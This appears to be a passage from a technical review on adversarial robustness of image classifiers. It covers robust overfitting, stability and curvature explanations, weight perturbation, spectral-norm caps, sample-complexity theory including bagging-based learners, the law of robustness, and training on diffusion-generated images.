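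Early stopping also changes how earlier progress looks. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, a large improvement on plain PGD training at the time. But that result used early stopping, and plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy dropped to 49.4% under their somewhat stronger attack. A new method that beats a fully trained baseline may therefore provide no more benefit than early stopping.

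### Stability and the kinks in the worst-case loss

One theoretical account of robust overfitting starts from algorithmic stability, which is how little the result of training changes when one training example is replaced. If the weights barely change, no single example had much influence, and the gap between training and test loss must be small on average.

Suppose two training runs use data that differ in one example. If the loss is smooth and convex and the learning rate is small enough, a gradient step can move the two sets of weights further apart only when it uses that example. This property fails in adversarial training, because the worst-case loss has kinks even where the ordinary loss has none.

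The kink appears even in a classifier with a single weight w. Suppose an example has input x = 1 and label +1, and the attack radius is 0.5. The worst-case margin is then w − 0.5|w|. Under logistic loss, the slope of the loss with respect to w is −0.75 just below w = 0 and −0.25 just above it. Two runs with weights of −0.001 and 0.001 therefore take quite different steps on the same example. In general, the jump in slope can be as large as a constant times the attack radius ε.

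Yue Xing and colleagues applied stability to adversarial training in 2021. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues followed in 2022 with the notion of approximate smoothness, which allows for such jumps. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extended the result to several computers that hold separate data and exchange weights. For convex losses and a constant learning rate μ, their bound after T steps is

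```
average gap in robust loss  ≤  2·a·μ·T·( b·ε + a/n )
```

Here a limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and b limits how fast its weight gradient changes with the input. The a/n part comes from the example that differs. The b·ε part comes from the kinks, which can increase the distance between the runs at every step. The b·ε part doesn't shrink with more data.

By itself this says only that the gap may widen. To get a late fall, Hosseini and colleagues add the error from not having trained long enough. Leaving out constants, and a further term that depends only on μ, the total is

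```
μ·T·( ε + 1/n )  +  1/(μ·T)
```

This falls at first and then rises. With n = 50,000, the minimum is at μT = 224 without an attack and at μT = 5.8 with an attack of ε = 0.03. The missing constants make the exact values meaningless, but the best stopping point clearly comes earlier under attack.

Their experiments used logistic regression on artificial data, with ten computers holding ten examples each. The robust gap grew with both ε and T, as the bound predicts, but they did not measure whether test robustness peaked and then fell.

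There are two reasons to doubt that this account explains the CIFAR-10 curves. If the learning rate changes, the bound grows with the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In the schedule of Rice and colleagues, the first 100 epochs contribute 95% of that sum, so nearly all of the bound's growth comes before the fall begins. The ε term also can't be accurate for large data sets, because it stays constant as n grows, while the Rademacher bounds for linear classifiers go to zero with or without an attack.

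Deep networks don't have convex losses. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) state a version that doesn't assume convexity, with an extra term that again grows with the number of steps and doesn't shrink with more data. As they write it, the term remains even when the attack radius is zero, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the attack.

### Curvature after the learning rate falls

Yuelin Xu and Xiao Zhang give a second account, which addresses the timing directly, in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* They tracked the curvature of the robust training loss epoch by epoch. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, give the curvature in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

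Gradient descent can't settle where the curvature is too high for its step size, because each step overshoots by more than the last. With learning rate μ and momentum m, which carries part of each step over into the next, the limit is

```
curvature  <  2·(1 + m) / μ
```

For m = 0.9, the limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. Each cut in the learning rate therefore lets training enter steeper regions of the loss than it could before.

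Xu and Zhang trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with the schedule of Rice and colleagues. At every epoch, they estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues and the variance v of the gradient between batches along the corresponding eigenvectors. From epoch 100 to epoch 150, the largest eigenvalues rose about fourfold and the variance about twofold, while robust test accuracy fell. When they trained on clean images instead, both quantities dropped to nearly zero after the second learning-rate cut.

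They connect this to generalization through a PAC-Bayes bound for the random weights that noisy gradient steps produce. One term in the bound is half the sum, over directions, of curvature times weight variance. In a steady state, a direction with curvature c has

```
curvature × weight variance  =  μ·v / ( (1 − m)·(2 − μ·c/(1 + m)) )
```

Cutting μ tenfold immediately shrinks this term, which matches the jump in test robustness right after the cut. The term then grows again as v and c increase, which matches the later decline in robustness.

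The match holds within each stage of training but not across the cut. After a tenfold cut, even if v doubles and c quadruples, the term is no more than a fifth of its earlier value, yet the gap between training and test accuracy has widened since the cut. The effect of batch size is also a problem for the account. Larger batches have less gradient noise, which should make the term smaller and the fall milder, but Xu and Zhang found stronger late degradation with larger batches. They attribute this to a different term of the bound, which grows when the weights vary too little. The account can therefore fit both experiments, but it doesn't firmly predict either result because it uses rising variance to explain one and shrinking variance to explain the other.

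They also argue that a low adversarial loss requires high curvature. If the loss is linear within radius ε, the ℓ2 adversarial loss equals the clean loss plus ε times the length of the input gradient g. The second derivative of that length contains a positive term that grows as g gets shorter. The proof ignores a negative correction, treating it as negligible. But in a two-class network that fits well, under the proof's approximation, small weight changes alter only the length of g, not its direction, so the correction cancels the positive term. The measured rise in curvature doesn't depend on this argument, but its cause is less certain than the proof suggests.

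### Flat minima and weight perturbation

If high curvature is the problem, training could look for flatter regions. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, give training a second adversary that changes the weights:

```
min over w of  max over ‖u‖ ≤ ρ of  (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of  loss( f(xᵢ + δᵢ; w + u), yᵢ ) ]
```

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) splits an objective of this kind into the loss at w plus the largest increase in loss within distance ρ of w. The second part measures sharpness, so the method penalizes a loss that rises steeply near w as well as a high loss at w. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) describes a procedure that attacks the images, moves the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss on those images, and then updates the weights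 to lower the loss at the perturbed position.

Wu and colleagues found that the flatness of the robust loss was closely related to the robust gap, and that several successful variants of adversarial training also produced flatter losses. Xu and Zhang found that weight perturbation limited the late growth of both curvature and gradient noise in their runs. It also left the training loss higher, and they suggest it may penalize some directions too heavily.

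Flatness has a close relation to spectral norms. Suppose that each layer's perturbation has a spectral norm of at most a fraction ρ of the layer's own norm, with ρ no larger than 1/L. The PAC-Bayes calculation for weight noise then limits the change in the score vector to

```
e · (B + ε) · S · L · ρ
```

where S is the product of the layers' spectral norms. A small S therefore guarantees scores that are stable under weight changes. A large S doesn't rule out stability, because the layers may stretch different directions. Weight perturbation tests the stability of the loss directly, where spectral normalization controls an upper limit on the change in the scores.

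The two methods may overlap in practice. Wu and colleagues plotted histograms of the weights in an 18-layer residual network and found that after weight perturbation, the values were smaller in the deeper layers and much the same in the shallower ones. But a histogram of weights doesn't determine a spectral norm, and when batch normalization follows a convolution, the size of the convolution's weights has little effect on what the network computes.

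### Memorized examples

Other explanations concern individual training images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists memorization of non-robust examples, along with sharp losses, among the main causes suspected in the empirical literature. Memorizing an odd image does more harm under attack than without one, because an adversarially trained network has to assign the right label throughout a ball of radius ε, rather than at one point as in ordinary training, and that ball may extend into a region where test images of another class lie.

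Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, give a similar account, in which fully perturbed images near the decision boundary leave fragmented regions embedded in one another. To test how much these images matter, they trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They defined boundary images as those the network classified correctly but for which an attack with a tenth of the usual radius could change the prediction. Reducing or removing the perturbations of boundary images barely affected robust accuracy and improved clean accuracy, whereas doing the same to the other images badly reduced robustness.

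So the network seems to learn little robustness from images it can barely classify. Fitting them late in training could plausibly do harm without any benefit, but the experiment addressed the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, not the late fall in robust accuracy.

In 2022 Chaojian Yu and colleagues offered a rival explanation, tracing robust overfitting to some of the attacked images with small loss, which the network already fits easily. This explanation suggests putting less emphasis in training on the easiest images rather than the hardest. *Does Order Matter* lists work that changes training according to which attacked examples drive the overfitting, so experiments can test the two explanations. Both could also be partly right, at different stages of training or on different data.

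### What layer norms could explain

The norm bounds hold at every training step, so they can explain when robust overfitting begins only if the quantities in them change at that point. If γ is set so that 5% of the training examples have a robust margin below it, the bound on robust test error is 5% plus a penalty that grows with √Φ/γ. The bound therefore rises late in training only if Φ/γ² rises.

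Growing norms alone wouldn't show this, because training may only be rescaling the network, which leaves the penalty unchanged. It would be informative to measure both Φ and the robust margins at each epoch as robust test accuracy peaks and then falls.

No such measurements seem to have appeared, though they may exist in work on other questions. The nearest evidence is indirect:

- *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) tracks the Lipschitz constant of networks with two and four layers. It rises over training, and certified accuracy, the share of examples with a proof of robustness, declines. But these networks are tiny, and a larger constant can weaken a proof without making the network easier to attack.
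- *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) reports 200-epoch runs of PGD training on CIFAR-10 with several strengths of weight decay. Where the cross-entropy loss outweighed the decay term, the weight norm was hard to reduce and robust validation results stopped improving steadily late in training. This comes closest to linking norms with the late fall. It concerns the total length of the weights, which says little about Φ.
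- Xu and Zhang's bound also contains the total squared length of the weights. After the cuts that term was much smaller than the main KL term, and they judge its influence negligible.
- *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares four convolutional architectures at the end of training. Layers of adversarially trained networks had ℓ∞ norms similar to or larger than those of ordinary networks. A penalty on these norms improved clean generalization and, if anything, slightly reduced robustness.

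Xiao, Fan and colleagues suggest that the large norms they measured after adversarial training lead to robust overfitting, but say that testing this fully would need larger experiments. They compared finished networks, so their results can't show whether Φ/γ² rose during the fall or had been high since epoch 50.

A hard cap on spectral norms would allow a cleaner test than weight decay does, because it applies in full at every step, whatever the learning rate. With momentum 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 and the usual decay strength of 0.0005, weight decay alone would shrink the weights to about 37% of their size in roughly 5 epochs. After the first learning rate cut, the same shrinkage would take 51 epochs, and after the second, more than 500. The cuts also shrink the gradient steps, so the balance between decay and gradient steps need not change, but the weights approach it far more slowly.

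If every layer reaches its cap before epoch 100 and stays there, the product of the spectral norms is constant for the rest of training. If robust test accuracy still falls, growth in that product can't be the cause, and any rise in Φ/γ² must come from smaller margins or larger Frobenius norms. If accuracy no longer falls, and the network still fits its training images about as well as before, the result supports the norm-based explanation. No published runs of this kind seem to continue well past the learning-rate cut.

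### Normalization beside the other remedies

The 2018 experiments don't provide the missing evidence, because they report only accuracies at the end of training. In those experiments, the cap often lowered training accuracy while test accuracy rose. Early stopping also makes the network fit the training images less closely, so the cap may have helped partly by preventing the last stage of fitting. In that case, the gains from the two methods wouldn't be additive, and an early-stopped network might benefit little from a cap.

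Weight averaging is another remedy that *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* lists as partly effective. It keeps a running average of the weights over many training steps and uses that average for predictions, which smooths out the noise of individual steps. It combines easily with a cap on the spectral norm, because the spectral norm of an average of matrices is never larger than the average of their spectral norms. If every checkpoint meets the cap, so does the averaged network.

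| Remedy | What it limits | Evidence on the late fall |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Length of training | Recovers almost all of the best accuracy in a direct test |
| Weight averaging | Noise between training steps | Partial remedy |
| Weight perturbation | Sharpness of the robust loss | Holds back late growth in curvature |
| Spectral normalization | Stretching by each layer | No published test past a learning-rate cut |

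Weight perturbation has the best recent results among the methods that change training itself. In the *S2O* experiments with a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, it added 3.5 points of AutoAttack accuracy to TRADES, while the penalty on correlated weights added 1.4. The spectral-norm penalty in *SpecFormer* added less than 2 points for the larger vision transformers on the same data. The architectures, training and penalties all differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. A fair comparison would use the same network and schedule for every method, choose the stopping epoch on held-out images, and report both the best and the final robust accuracy.

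## How many samples robust learning needs

The remedies compared so far all use a fixed training set. If that set is too small to determine a robust classifier, neither capping the weights nor stopping training early can produce one. Two theoretical results about how much data is enough seem to conflict. For some simple kinds of data, every learning algorithm needs far more examples to classify accurately under attack than without one. But for guarantees that must hold for all data, an attack increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor, provided the learner combines many classifiers.

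### Two Gaussian classes

Schmidt and colleagues studied a problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, whose typical images are θ and −θ. Each example is its class's typical image plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s in each of the D pixels. θ has length √D, so its entries have a typical size of 1, while s may be as large as a constant times D^(1/4). With that much noise, a single pixel is almost useless for telling the classes apart, but all the pixels together separate them well.

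Suppose D = 3,072, as for CIFAR-10, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and s = 4. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average as its weight vector w. With one training example, w is θ plus noise. The margin y(w·x) of a new example has a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of about 940, so the classifier gets about 1 in 2,000 new examples wrong.

An ℓ∞ attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin, as for any linear classifier. The noise in w contributes nothing to the average margin, but it makes ‖w‖₁ about 3.3 times D, where θ itself would give D. At ε = 0.5 the attack therefore subtracts about 1.65·D from an average margin of D. More examples average the noise away:

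| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 98% |
| 4 | below 0.01% | 26% |
| 16 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for radii ε up to 1/4, this learner reaches a robust error of 1% with on the order of ε²√D examples. If ε is below D^(−1/4)/4, which is 0.034 here, one example is enough.

### A lower bound for every algorithm

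The same paper proves that no algorithm, linear or not, can learn robustly from fewer than about ε²√D/log D examples when s is of order D^(1/4), so the need for more examples is not just a weakness of averaging. For D = 3,072, √D/log D is about 55.4/8.0 = 6.9, using the natural logarithm and leaving out ε² and an unknown constant.

In the proof, the entries of θ are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a vector m. Given these examples, a new example of class +1 follows a Gaussian centred on m, and one of class −1 follows an equally wide Gaussian centred on −m. If no entry of m is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from every example of class +1 and add it to every example of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than chance.

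The entries of m have standard deviation √(n/(s² + n)), so the bound is

```
expected robust error  ≥  ½ · P[ √(n/(s² + n)) · max |vᵢ|  ≤  ε ]
```

where v has D independent standard normal entries. With few examples, m is small enough for the attacker to erase. The attack doesn't depend on the classifier, so the same perturbation works against any network trained on those examples.

The theorem is weak at CIFAR-10's dimension of 3,072. The largest of that many standard normal entries is typically about 3.7, so with s = 4 and ε = 0.5 the condition fails even for one example. The separation appears at higher dimensions. For a colour image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, D is 3 million, and scaling the noise with D^(1/4) gives s of about 22. One example still gives a clean error of about 0.03%, but every algorithm trained on four examples has an expected robust error of at least 47%.

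### Binary pixels

In the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, each pixel is either 1 or −1 and matches the typical image of its class with probability ½ + t, where t is at least a constant times D^(−1/4). For D = 3,072 and t = 0.134, a pixel matches 63% of the time. One training example again gives an accurate linear classifier. Its margin averages 4t²D, or about 222, with a standard deviation of about 55.

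This classifier is very fragile. Because ‖w‖₁ is 3,072, an attack of radius 0.072 cancels the average margin. Other linear classifiers are more robust, but they need on the order of ε²D/log D examples, and none can resist an attack of radius above 3t.

A classifier can avoid this problem with a nonlinear first step. If it replaces every positive pixel by 1 and every negative pixel by −1 before computing its score, it restores the original image exactly after any attack of radius below 1, so one example is enough for robust learning too. The two models are about equally easy to learn without an attack, so clean sample complexity is a poor guide to robust sample complexity. Linear classifiers need extra data in the binary model because of the limits of linear functions, while the extra data needed in the Gaussian model is due to the data distribution itself.

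### Training on fractions of image data sets

Schmidt and colleagues then used PGD to train networks on nested random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each subset size and test radius, they kept the best result over several training radii and network sizes. Reaching a given robust accuracy took considerably more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

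They also replaced the first convolution with a fixed layer that separates dark from bright pixels. On MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, this greatly reduced the number of images that robust training needed. On CIFAR-10 it made no significant difference. The layer can only reduce the set of functions a network can represent, so on MNIST a restriction suited to the data improved robust generalization.

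In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how training data affects robustness and likewise concluded that robust models need more examples, and more still in higher dimensions. They caution that most of the formal results use simple artificial distributions. In the image experiments, every curve comes from single networks with adversarial training, so the curves measure how much data this procedure needs, which may be more than the best possible procedure would need.

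### When a single minimizer fails

Other results give guarantees that hold for any data distribution. They model the learner's options as a class of functions with VC dimension V, and the attack as a set of allowed perturbations for each input. Without an attack, a learner can reach an error of α with about V/α examples if some function in the class makes no errors. If even the best function makes errors, the learner needs about V/α² examples to come within α of that function's error.

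Adversarial training is usually idealized as robust empirical risk minimization, which picks the function in the class with the smallest worst-case error on the training set. In 2019, Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved that this method fails for some classes with VC dimension 1, as does every other proper learner, meaning one that must output a function from the class.

For example, take 1,500 images with label +1, whose sets of allowed perturbations don't overlap. Each function in the class has a list of 500 of these images. It outputs −1 at one weak point in the perturbation set of each listed image, and +1 everywhere else, including on all the clean images. No two functions share a weak point. The VC dimension is 1, because labelling two points in every possible way would need two functions that output −1 at the same point.

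Suppose that the data come from 1,000 of the images, chosen at random, and that the class contains a function whose list is exactly the other 500, so that this function has no robust error. A learner that has seen 500 of the 1,000 images can't tell which of the 1,000 images it hasn't seen belong to the data. Any function that fits the training set has a list of 500 unseen images, and on average half of them belong to the data. The learner's robust test error is therefore about 25%, although its clean error and robust training error are both zero. Scaling up the example gives the same result for a larger training set.

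Yet the majority vote of any three different functions in this class is right everywhere, because at most one of them is wrong at any given point. The vote is not in the class, so a proper learner can't use it.

### Voting among robust minimizers

The 2019 paper already had an improper learner that worked for every class of finite VC dimension, but the number of examples in its guarantee could grow exponentially with V. In 2026 two papers independently removed this growth. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, did so for the case where some function in the class has no robust error. Slightly later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved the same rate by a different argument and also obtained the best possible rate for the general case. Their bound, which holds with probability at least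 1 − η, is

```
robust error  ≤  R + C·( √( R·(V + ln(1/η)) / n )  +  (V + ln(1/η)) / n )
```

where R is the lowest robust error in the class and C is a constant. It gives V/α examples when R is zero and V/α² in general, for any perturbation sets. An attacker who changes nothing is a special case, so no method can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. Montasser's result for the general case has additional logarithmic factors.

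Both methods use bagging, which trains many classifiers on random parts of the training set and lets them vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, every subset of the n examples gets its own robust minimizer, and the majority decides. Their proof for R = 0 removes one training example at a time and counts the examples that the vote of the remaining data gets wrong under attack. Call this number q. The proof shows that q is at most 60V in four steps:

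1. For each of the q examples, choose one perturbed input at which the vote is wrong. These q inputs stay fixed from here on.
2. At least half of the minimizers trained without such an example are wrong at its chosen input. Minimizers trained with the example are right there, because they fit it under every allowed perturbation. So at least a quarter of all minimizers are wrong at each chosen input, and it follows that at least 1/16 of all minimizers are wrong at q/5 or more of these inputs.
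3. A class of VC dimension V can produce at most (e·q/V)^V patterns of right and wrong answers on q fixed inputs, if q is at least V. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from a share of at least 1/(16·(e·q/V)^V) of all subsets.
4. A subset can produce that pattern only if it omits every example the pattern gets wrong. At most a share of 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do.

Steps 3 and 4 require 2^(q/5) to be at most 16·(e·q/V)^V. The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially. For V = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so q must be smaller than 60. The removed example serves as a new test example, so the expected robust test error is at most about 60V/n. A further vote among classifiers trained on the first n/4, n/4 + 1, and so on up to n − 1 examples turns this bound on the expected error into one that holds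 with high probability.

Montasser explains the vote's advantage over a single minimizer by the order in which the classifier and the perturbation are chosen. An attacker facing one classifier picks the perturbation after seeing that classifier, but to defeat a vote, the same perturbation has to fool half of the classifiers at once. In the example with 1,500 images, an attacker can easily fool one classifier but cannot fool half of them with a single perturbation.

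The vote needs only a random sample of the 2ⁿ subsets, about as many as the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension when inputs and functions swap roles. The dual dimension can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1, or 2,047 for V = 10. Montasser proved that for some classes, a learner that makes fewer calls than this to a robust minimizer can fail however many examples it has. The dual dimension is much smaller for many natural classes, and it is polynomial in V for networks of threshold units.

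None of these results predicts the robust accuracy of an image classifier. The three-layer example network used for the PAC-Bayes bound has a VC dimension of about 90,000, so with 50,000 examples 60V/n is 108 and the theorem's bound is vacuous. The theorem also assumes exact minimizers, whereas in practice networks are adversarially trained with PGD. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting among adversarially trained networks would narrow the robust gap or reduce robust overfitting.

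### How both results can be true

The 2026 rates apply to the hardest distributions, while the lower bound for the Gaussian model applies to an easy one. Linear classifiers without a bias on 3,072 pixels have V = 3,072. For an error of 1%, V/α is about 307,000 examples, ignoring constants, and some distributions require that many even without an attack. In the Gaussian model, an ordinary learner needs one example and a robust learner needs on the order of √D, which is still far fewer than 307,000. An attack can therefore make an easy distribution much harder to learn without making the hardest distribution any harder.

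The 2026 results also depend on their definition of a robust error, which is any input in the perturbation set that the classifier doesn't give the original label. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, instead compares the classifier's output with the true label of the perturbed input, which may differ from the original one. Under this definition, no non-trivial class is robustly learnable for all distributions, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. This is because two possible labelling functions may agree on every input that the data can contain but disagree on a neighbouring input, so a learner can't distinguish them from any training set. The two definitions rarely differ for small changes to photographs, where the label should stay the same.

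### What a cap can change

Capping the spectral norms narrows the set of functions that a single minimizer searches, at least if those functions must also reach a given margin, but it adds no information about the data. In the Gaussian model, the lower bound also applies to training under a cap, so such training can't succeed with fewer examples than the bound requires.

When the learner causes the failure, restricting its function class can help. The functions in the example with 1,500 images change their output abruptly at isolated points. If a score is at least γ at a clean image and at most −γ at a weak point within distance ε, its Lipschitz constant is at least 2γ/ε. A cap on the constant below this value excludes every function with such a weak point, but it helps only if the class also contains a smooth function that fits the data. The class in the example contains no such function,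 so a cap would not work there, though a vote would.

### The law of robustness

A cap also limits which labels a network can memorize. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many parameters. Suppose some of the variation in the labels is pure noise, and a function with P parameters of moderate size fits the training labels more closely than the noise level. For inputs scaled to a length of about 1, its Lipschitz constant K then satisfies, leaving out constants and logarithms,

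```
K  ≥  √( n·D / P )
```

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional Gaussians and spheres. Under isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant K is nearly constant on most inputs and deviates from its average by d with probability of only about exp(−D·d²/K²). To fit the noise, a function must deviate in the right direction on many of the n examples at once, and a single fixed function does this with probability of about exp(−nD/K²). A class with P parameters behaves roughly like a list of exp(P) functions, so one of them is likely to fit the noise only if P is at least about nD/K², which gives the bound. The argument resembles the one for Rademacher complexity.

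For CIFAR-10, n = 50,000 and D = 3,072:

| Parameters | Lower bound on K |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 10 million | 3.9 |
| 154 million | 1 |

About n parameters are enough to fit the labels, and keeping K constant while fitting them takes D times as many. A K of 3.9 would not make a network fragile. An ℓ∞ attack of 8 brightness levels can move a typical CIFAR-10 image by about 6% of its length, which at this K would change an output by at most 0.25 when the labels are 1 and −1. The law therefore doesn't explain why networks with ten million parameters fail under such attacks.

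The law also doesn't explain why the cap in the 2018 experiments made random labels hard to fit. With five layers capped at 1.60 and the inputs rescaled from an average length of 49 to 1, K could still be as large as 510. That is far more than the law requires for memorization, so the cap must have made the labels hard to fit mainly by affecting training.

For data without isoperimetry, the requirement may be much weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound of order √(n/P) for general distributions, which suggests that on the order of n parameters may be enough. With ten million parameters, this bound is only 0.07. The same line of work gives a bound of order n^(1/D), which doesn't depend on P. For CIFAR-10 this is 1.004, so it hardly depends on n either.

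Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law connects to robust generalization. *Does Order Matter*, the 2026 paper whose forced gap for noisy regression appeared earlier, addresses this question for squared loss. It shows that replacing the clean loss with the worst-case loss leaves the n^(1/D) order unchanged. It also gives a bound on K that depends on the attack radius ε, but only for functions with small robust loss. With label noise of variance 0.25 and a clean training error of 0.04, this bound approaches K ≥ 0.3/ε as n grows. A function with a smaller K can't fit the noise that closely, because it would have a forced gap that unlimited data doesn't allow.

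The second result needs enormous amounts of data in high dimensions because its correction terms shrink like n^(−1/D). For D = 3,072, bringing that factor down to one half takes about 10^925 examples. The paper also notes that its bound doesn't involve the number of parameters, so it doesn't turn the original law into a statement about the robust gap of a network of a given size.

### Unlabeled images

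Wang and colleagues proved that, in the Gaussian model, on the order of √D unlabelled examples can supply the extra data that robustness needs. A classifier built from the labelled data assigns labels to the new inputs, and a second classifier averages the results. In the example with s = 4, a classifier trained on one labelled image is wrong about once in 2,000 images, so it would almost certainly label 16 more correctly. The classifier that averages them then resists the attack with ε = 0.5.

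With real images, however, a classifier's guesses are wrong most often on the images it could learn the most from. The theorem also assumes that the unlabeled examples are new. Wang and colleagues note that adversarial training studies often avoid extra data to keep comparisons fair, and use altered copies of the training images instead. These copies are not independent examples, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to them. New images clearly help in practice. For example, Rice and colleagues saw a gain of 6.5 points on CIFAR-10.

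### Generated images

Most recent gains come from images generated by diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images in many small steps. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe adversarial training on large numbers of these images as arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. Their CIFAR-10 experiments use 1 million, 20 million or 50 million generated images, compared with 50,000 real ones.

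*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, reports that the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74%. The network that reached this trained on 300 million generated images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. In 2018, when Schmidt and colleagues wrote, the best published network reached 47%. Larger networks and longer training account for part of the rise, so the images can't account for all of it.

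The result is still relevant to the lower bounds. Huang and colleagues explain that the standard recipe, which the record network also follows, uses no additional real data to train the diffusion model. The generator and classifier together are therefore an algorithm that learns from the original training set. If that algorithm reaches 74%, the original images contained enough information for 74%, and a shortage of data can't have held the 2018 network at 47%. Much of the robust gap at that time was therefore due to the learner, and a better restriction or training method can help reduce that kind of gap.

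Accuracy may not rise much further this way. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a fitted trend in which robust accuracy levels off near 90% and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as the record. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attributes part of this ceiling to attacked images that no longer show their original class and also fool people. It also reports that better generated images make adversarial training more efficient, so the quality of the images matters as well as their number.

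These figures are accuracies on test images, so they don't show how the robust gap changes. A network that sees hundreds of millions of generated images has little opportunity to memorize any of them, so its robust accuracy on those images should be close to its robust accuracy on new ones from the same generator. The remaining gap to real test images would then come mainly from differences between generated and real images rather than from memorization. Separating the two effects would require measuring robust accuracy on the generated training images, fresh generated images, the real training images and the real test images.

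*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) studied this mismatch for clean accuracy, using generators that saw only the classifier's own training data. Generated images helped most when classifiers could barely distinguish them from real images and had room to improve. Adversarially trained networks have a lot of room to improve, which may be why they benefit so much. With the same number of training steps, ordinary augmentation achieved most of the largest gains in the study. Comparisons of robust accuracy need the same control, because a network given 50 million extra images often trains for longer.

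Networks with limited Lipschitz constants also improve with more data. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that generated images raise certified accuracy by up to 8 points. One study it cites found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points. At that rate, going from 50,000 to 300 million images would add 63 points, so the trend has to flatten well before that. The gains show that limiting the Lipschitz constant doesn't replace data, even in networks that enforce the limit exactly.
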